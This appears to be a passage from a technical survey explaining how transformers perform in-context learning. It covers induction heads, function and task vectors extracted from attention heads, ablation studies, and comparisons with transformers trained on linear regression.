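Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in transformers of every size. They studied 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters and measured in-context learning in the broad sense, as the fall in loss between the 50th and the 500th token.

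In-context learning appeared abruptly in every model with more than one layer, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Before then, the loss at the 500th token was less than 0.15 below the loss at the 50th. The difference then grew to about 0.4 and stayed near that level until training ended. A difference of 0.4 means that the model gave the correct token roughly 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads formed in the same period as the abrupt change. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

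The models' predictions changed in the way induction heads would cause. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, they became better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys". They became worse at predicting "Potter" the first time it followed "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

Two things that happen together need not be cause and effect, so the researchers changed the architecture. They let each head mix a token's key with the key of the token before it:

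k_j ← s·k_j + (1 − s)·k_{j−1},

where training sets s between 0 and 1. This does the work of the previous-token head, so one layer is enough for an induction head. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual.

The researchers also removed attention heads from trained models. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models with feed-forward networks, removing induction heads also weakened in-context learning, but the researchers consider this only suggestive evidence that the heads account for most of it, because attention and feed-forward layers interact. They did not remove heads from their large models, where the evidence is mainly that induction heads formed at about the same time as in-context learning improved. Other mechanisms that need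 two layers may have formed in the same period.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a similar jump in a two-layer transformer trained to choose the correct label from two in its prompt. The network first guessed between them, then reached 99.99% accuracy when induction heads formed. Cutting the direct path from the first layer's heads to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 points, as expected if those heads now work through the second layer.

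### From copying to matching by meaning

Olsson and colleagues suggest that some induction heads apply their copying rule to similar tokens instead of identical ones. This could help with translation, where exact copying fails if the translated word has not appeared before. They found examples in their 13-billion-parameter model. When the model read the same sentence in English, French and German, one of these heads attended from each word to the earlier translation of the word that should come next.

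Another head worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple snake: 2", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and the second an animal or a fruit. At the colon, it put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. Both heads also copied random sequences, so they met the strict definition of an induction head. These few selected examples show what induction heads can do, but not how much of a large model's in-context learning such heads explain.

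### Extracting a function vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for attention heads that carry information about the task itself. Their method has four steps.

1. They give the model many prompts for one task, such as finding antonyms, and record each head's output at the last token. Averaging over prompts removes most of what is specific to one query.
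2. They shuffle the outputs among the examples, which makes the model less likely to answer correctly. Then they replace one head's output with its average from the intact prompts and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
3. They repeat this for every head and many tasks, and keep the heads with the largest average effect. For GPT-J, they kept 10 of 448.
4. They add up the average outputs of these heads for one task. The sum is the function vector for that task.

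To test the vector, they added it to the last token's activation about a third of the way through the network. The next table gives the average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, French translation and national capitals. It covers only queries that the model answers correctly with ten intact examples.

| Prompt | GPT-J | GPT-J with function vector | Llama 2 70B | Llama 2 70B with function vector |
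|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query only | 5.5% | 57.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Examples with shuffled outputs | 39.1% | 90.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

Adding the average activation of a whole layer to GPT-J, instead of the selected heads' outputs, gave only 9.5% on prompts with no examples.

The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J completed "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", adding the antonym vector raised the share of antonyms from 2.4% to 52.7%. Adding a vector in the late layers had little effect. Todd and colleagues infer that the vector triggers a computation in the layers that follow, rather than containing the answers.

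Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, reached a similar result with a simpler method. (Their "task vectors" are function vectors in the sense used here, not the weight vectors of a regression problem.) They gave the model some examples and a dummy query, and stored the entire middle-layer activation at the final arrow. They then ran the model on a new query alone and replaced the activation at its arrow with the stored one. Across 18 tasks and models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, this preserved 80% to 90% of normal accuracy. With neither examples nor a stored vector, the models reached only 10% to 20%.

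In a further test, the researchers prompted the model with examples of one task and inserted the vector for another. When the examples were of "next letter" and the vector was for "to uppercase", LLaMA 7B gave the uppercase letter 77% of the time. The inserted vector mostly overrode the examples, even though later layers could still attend to them.

Hendel and colleagues describe in-context learning as two functions. One turns the examples S into a vector θ(S), and the other computes the answer f(x; θ) from the query x and that vector. Linear regression has this form, with the estimated weights as θ and f(x; θ) = θ·x.

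### Removing each kind of head

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared how much induction heads and function-vector heads matter for tasks with examples, using 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head by its attention pattern on repeated random tokens and by Todd and colleagues' measure of its effect on the correct answer. They called the top 2% on the first score induction heads and the top 2% on the second function-vector heads.

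Induction heads and function-vector heads did not overlap in seven of the models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the others. But function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and induction heads ranked similarly high on the function-vector score. A drop in performance after removing one group could therefore come from losing the function attributed to the other.

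The researchers removed a head by replacing its output with its average output over all tasks. They tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the difference grew with model size. They then removed induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, this lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy considerably. In the smallest model, removing either kind of head had similar effects.

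The result was reversed on the loss difference that Olsson and colleagues had used. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads, although the gap was smaller in larger models. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the two senses of in-context learning. Induction heads help a model predict later text in general, while function-vector heads help it do a task from examples.

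The comparison favours function-vector heads in one respect, because the researchers chose them for their effect on tasks with examples in the prompt, but chose induction heads for their attention pattern. Testing the heads on different tasks from those used to select them reduces this bias but does not remove it.

The effect of removing induction heads also depends on the kind of task. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested language models on artificial token sequences, where knowledge of familiar tasks helps little. Removing the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance and made a model with 3 billion much worse. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

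Some function-vector heads may develop from induction heads during training. In Yin and Steinhardt's Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction helps the model develop the more effective function-vector mechanism. Removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurt accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with another explanation they consider, that these heads do both jobs.

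### How examples combine

In regression, one gradient step from zero adds up a term y_i x_i for each example. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, found that function vectors are also approximately sums over examples. They blocked attention so that the last token could see only example i and the query, which gave a vector v_i for that example. They then fitted the function vector v of the full prompt as

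v ≈ Σ_i c_i v_i,

with one coefficient c_i for each position in the prompt, the same for all prompts in a batch. The average cosine between the fitted and actual vectors was at least 0.925. Adding the fitted vector to a prompt without examples also restored most of the accuracy that the actual vector gave.

On ordinary prompts, the heads attended more to recent examples. The researchers also built prompts in which two thirds of the examples fitted more than one rule. An example whose output equals its input, for instance, could illustrate either copying or a change of characters that leaves that word unchanged. On these prompts, the heads attended more to the examples that fitted only one rule. When examples could attend to earlier ones, this preference was stronger and the resulting function vectors worked better.

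Least squares also adjusts each example's contribution based on the others, but it can change the contribution's direction as well as its size. In the running example, the first example alone gives the weight vector (2, 0). With both examples, the first contributes (2, −2) and the second (0, 1), for a total of (2, −1). In the language models, changing how much attention each example received helped most consistently, while changing the content of the examples' vectors had mixed effects.

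A function vector forms at particular tokens rather than building up steadily as the model reads. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, took activations from different positions in prompts given to Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. The activation at the colon just before an answer could make the model do the task on a new query, and it worked better when more examples came before it. Most other formatting tokens did not produce a usable vector. However, a linear classifier could identify which of 14 tasks a prompt contained from activations throughout the prompt. An activation can therefore contain information about the task without being able to make the model do it.

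### When one vector is not enough

Li and colleagues found that the method largely failed on two tasks: counting colours and counting fruit in a list of three words. The models got better at both with more examples, but a vector taken after 32 examples recovered less than half of that accuracy.

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, used regression theory to predict another failure. They trained linear attention models on tasks y = Wx, where y is a vector and W a matrix, with an extra token between each input and output standing in for the arrow. The first layer joined each input to its output and formed weighted sums of the examples at the arrow tokens. They conjecture that a function vector in a language model likewise acts as a single combined example (x̃, ỹ).

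One gradient step from zero on that example gives a matrix proportional to ỹx̃ᵀ, which turns every input into a multiple of ỹ. Suppose a task must work in both directions, so that y = Wx and x = Wy. Both x and y are then multiples of ỹ, so y = kx and x = ky for some number k. Then k² = 1, so the matrix works only if y = x or y = −x.

The researchers tested this on Llama-7B, with ten examples per prompt:

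| Task | Examples in prompt | Function vector |
|---|---|---|
| Lowercase to uppercase | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Uppercase to lowercase | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Both directions mixed | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Singular and plural, both directions mixed | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Copying letters | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Antonyms | 0.83 | 0.73 |

The last two tasks are the exceptions the theory allows, if opposites have roughly opposite vectors. This is a rare case of regression theory predicting a new result in a language model.

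However, the theory cannot be the whole explanation. Taken literally, it also rules out turning "a" into "A" and "b" into "B", because the matrix sends every input to a multiple of ỹ, yet the function vector does this 91% of the time. The language model must supply most of the mapping from its own parameters. The function vector might also fail on mixed tasks for a simpler reason: it may encode only the direction of the mapping that suited the query in its original prompt, which would be right for about half of new queries.

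Harder tasks expose a more general limit. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, start from an exact identity for a softmax attention head. Let c be the share of its attention that goes to tokens outside the examples, u′ the output it would have if it ignored the examples, and b the examples' contribution to the weighted sum of values. The head's output is then

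u = c·u′ + b.

A function vector adds something like b but leaves out c, which shrinks the part that depends on the query. Xiong and colleagues measured b and c throughout the network, averaged them over several queries, and applied the averages to new queries without examples. They tested this method on eight tasks, from translation to mathematical word problems, with four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The method did better overall than fixed vectors, which failed on problems that need several steps of reasoning. The identity holds for any attention head, so the informative result is that averages from some queries work on others. Only a few positions and layers mattered, and they differed between tasks.

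*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) finds that some function-vector heads in three Pythia models support the correct answer and others suppress it. Removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. A group of heads can therefore have a small total effect even when its individual heads have large effects. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) identifies another set of heads that represent the task in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and few of them are function-vector heads.

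### Function vectors in regression models

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, tried the same extraction on transformers trained on six-dimensional linear regression. They took the activation at an example's output and inserted it into a prompt containing only a placeholder and a query. In a three-layer model, the squared error was about 0.25, versus about 1.2 for guessing. The activation therefore carried a usable summary of w. This is stronger evidence than Akyürek and colleagues got by reading w with a probe, because the network itself used the summary to answer a new query.

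But the summary appeared only when the prompt began with a placeholder and had no extra token between input and output. In deeper models, information about the task was spread over several layers. In an eight-layer model, the extracted vector was almost useless, although the model still did regression well. Adding the extracted vector's error to the training loss made the vector nearly as good as the full prompt, except when it was taken from the earliest layers.

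Dong and colleagues' linear models also show that a model can learn from its prompt without gathering the result into one portable vector. The sums at the arrows did not lower the error, since models trained without arrows did equally well. They helped only when the researchers randomly deleted tokens during training, because they then served as a backup.

### Low-dimensional task representations

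A function vector has thousands of entries, but most of them may be irrelevant. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, start from regression tasks whose weight vectors all lie in the same small subspace:

w = Uβ,

where U has d rows and r columns, with r much smaller than d. A learner that knows U only has to estimate the r numbers in β. (The models that Hill and colleagues trained on a 5-dimensional subspace behaved this way.) Tang and colleagues proved that ridge regression on all d dimensions splits exactly into an estimate of β and an error that leaks in from the other directions.

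They then looked for a small subspace of Llama-3-8B's activations, using prompts whose examples illustrate factual relations. They ran the model on an intact prompt and on a corrupted one whose examples no longer showed a consistent relation, and copied part of the activation from the first run into the second. Copying only a subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions, out of 4,096, restored 78.8% of the accuracy lost to corruption, while copying the remaining dimensions restored none. Random subspaces of the same size had little effect, and inserting activations for a different relation moved the predictions towards that relation.

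This is good evidence that a small part of the activation is enough to convey which relation the examples show. It is weaker evidence that the model estimates β the way ridge regression does, because any method that identifies a relation could store its result in a small subspace. Tang and colleagues use the regression analysis to motivate the experiment and do not claim to have found the full circuit.

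### What corresponds to regression and what does not

The first step of an induction head has a close counterpart in regression models. When inputs and outputs arrive as separate tokens, the model has to link each output to its input before it can use the pair. The previous-token head makes this link in a language model. The first layer appears to make it in von Oswald and colleagues' two-layer regression model and does make it in Dong and colleagues' linear models.

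The second step is also related to a gradient step. One gradient step from zero weights predicts a multiple of Σ_i y_i (x_i·x_query). If tokens were represented by orthogonal unit vectors, the dot product would be 1 for identical tokens and 0 for different ones. The sum would then contain only the outputs that followed earlier copies of the query, which is what an induction head retrieves. Inputs in regression tasks almost never repeat, so exact copying doesn't help, and the model has to combine examples that each carry partial information about w.

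In both kinds of model, researchers have found a compact summary of the examples that the network can apply to a new query. A regression model has no stored ability for a new w, so its summary is an estimate of w, which contains everything needed to compute w·x. A language model's vector for national capitals need not contain any capitals, because the model learned those in pretraining. The vector only has to indicate which of the model's abilities to use. When Hendel and colleagues converted function vectors into the words they make most probable, the list for French-to-English translation included "English" and the list for capitals included "capital", although neither word was in the prompts.

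Gibson and colleagues found the closest small-scale counterpart in transformers trained on Markov chains, which use a vector to identify memorised chains and an induction head to handle new ones. The language-model results loosely match this pattern, since function vectors work best on familiar tasks and induction heads matter most on unfamiliar token sequences. But a language model can also learn a mapping absent from its training text, such as which of two people wrote a message, and the function-vector experiments on translation, antonyms and capitals do not test this.
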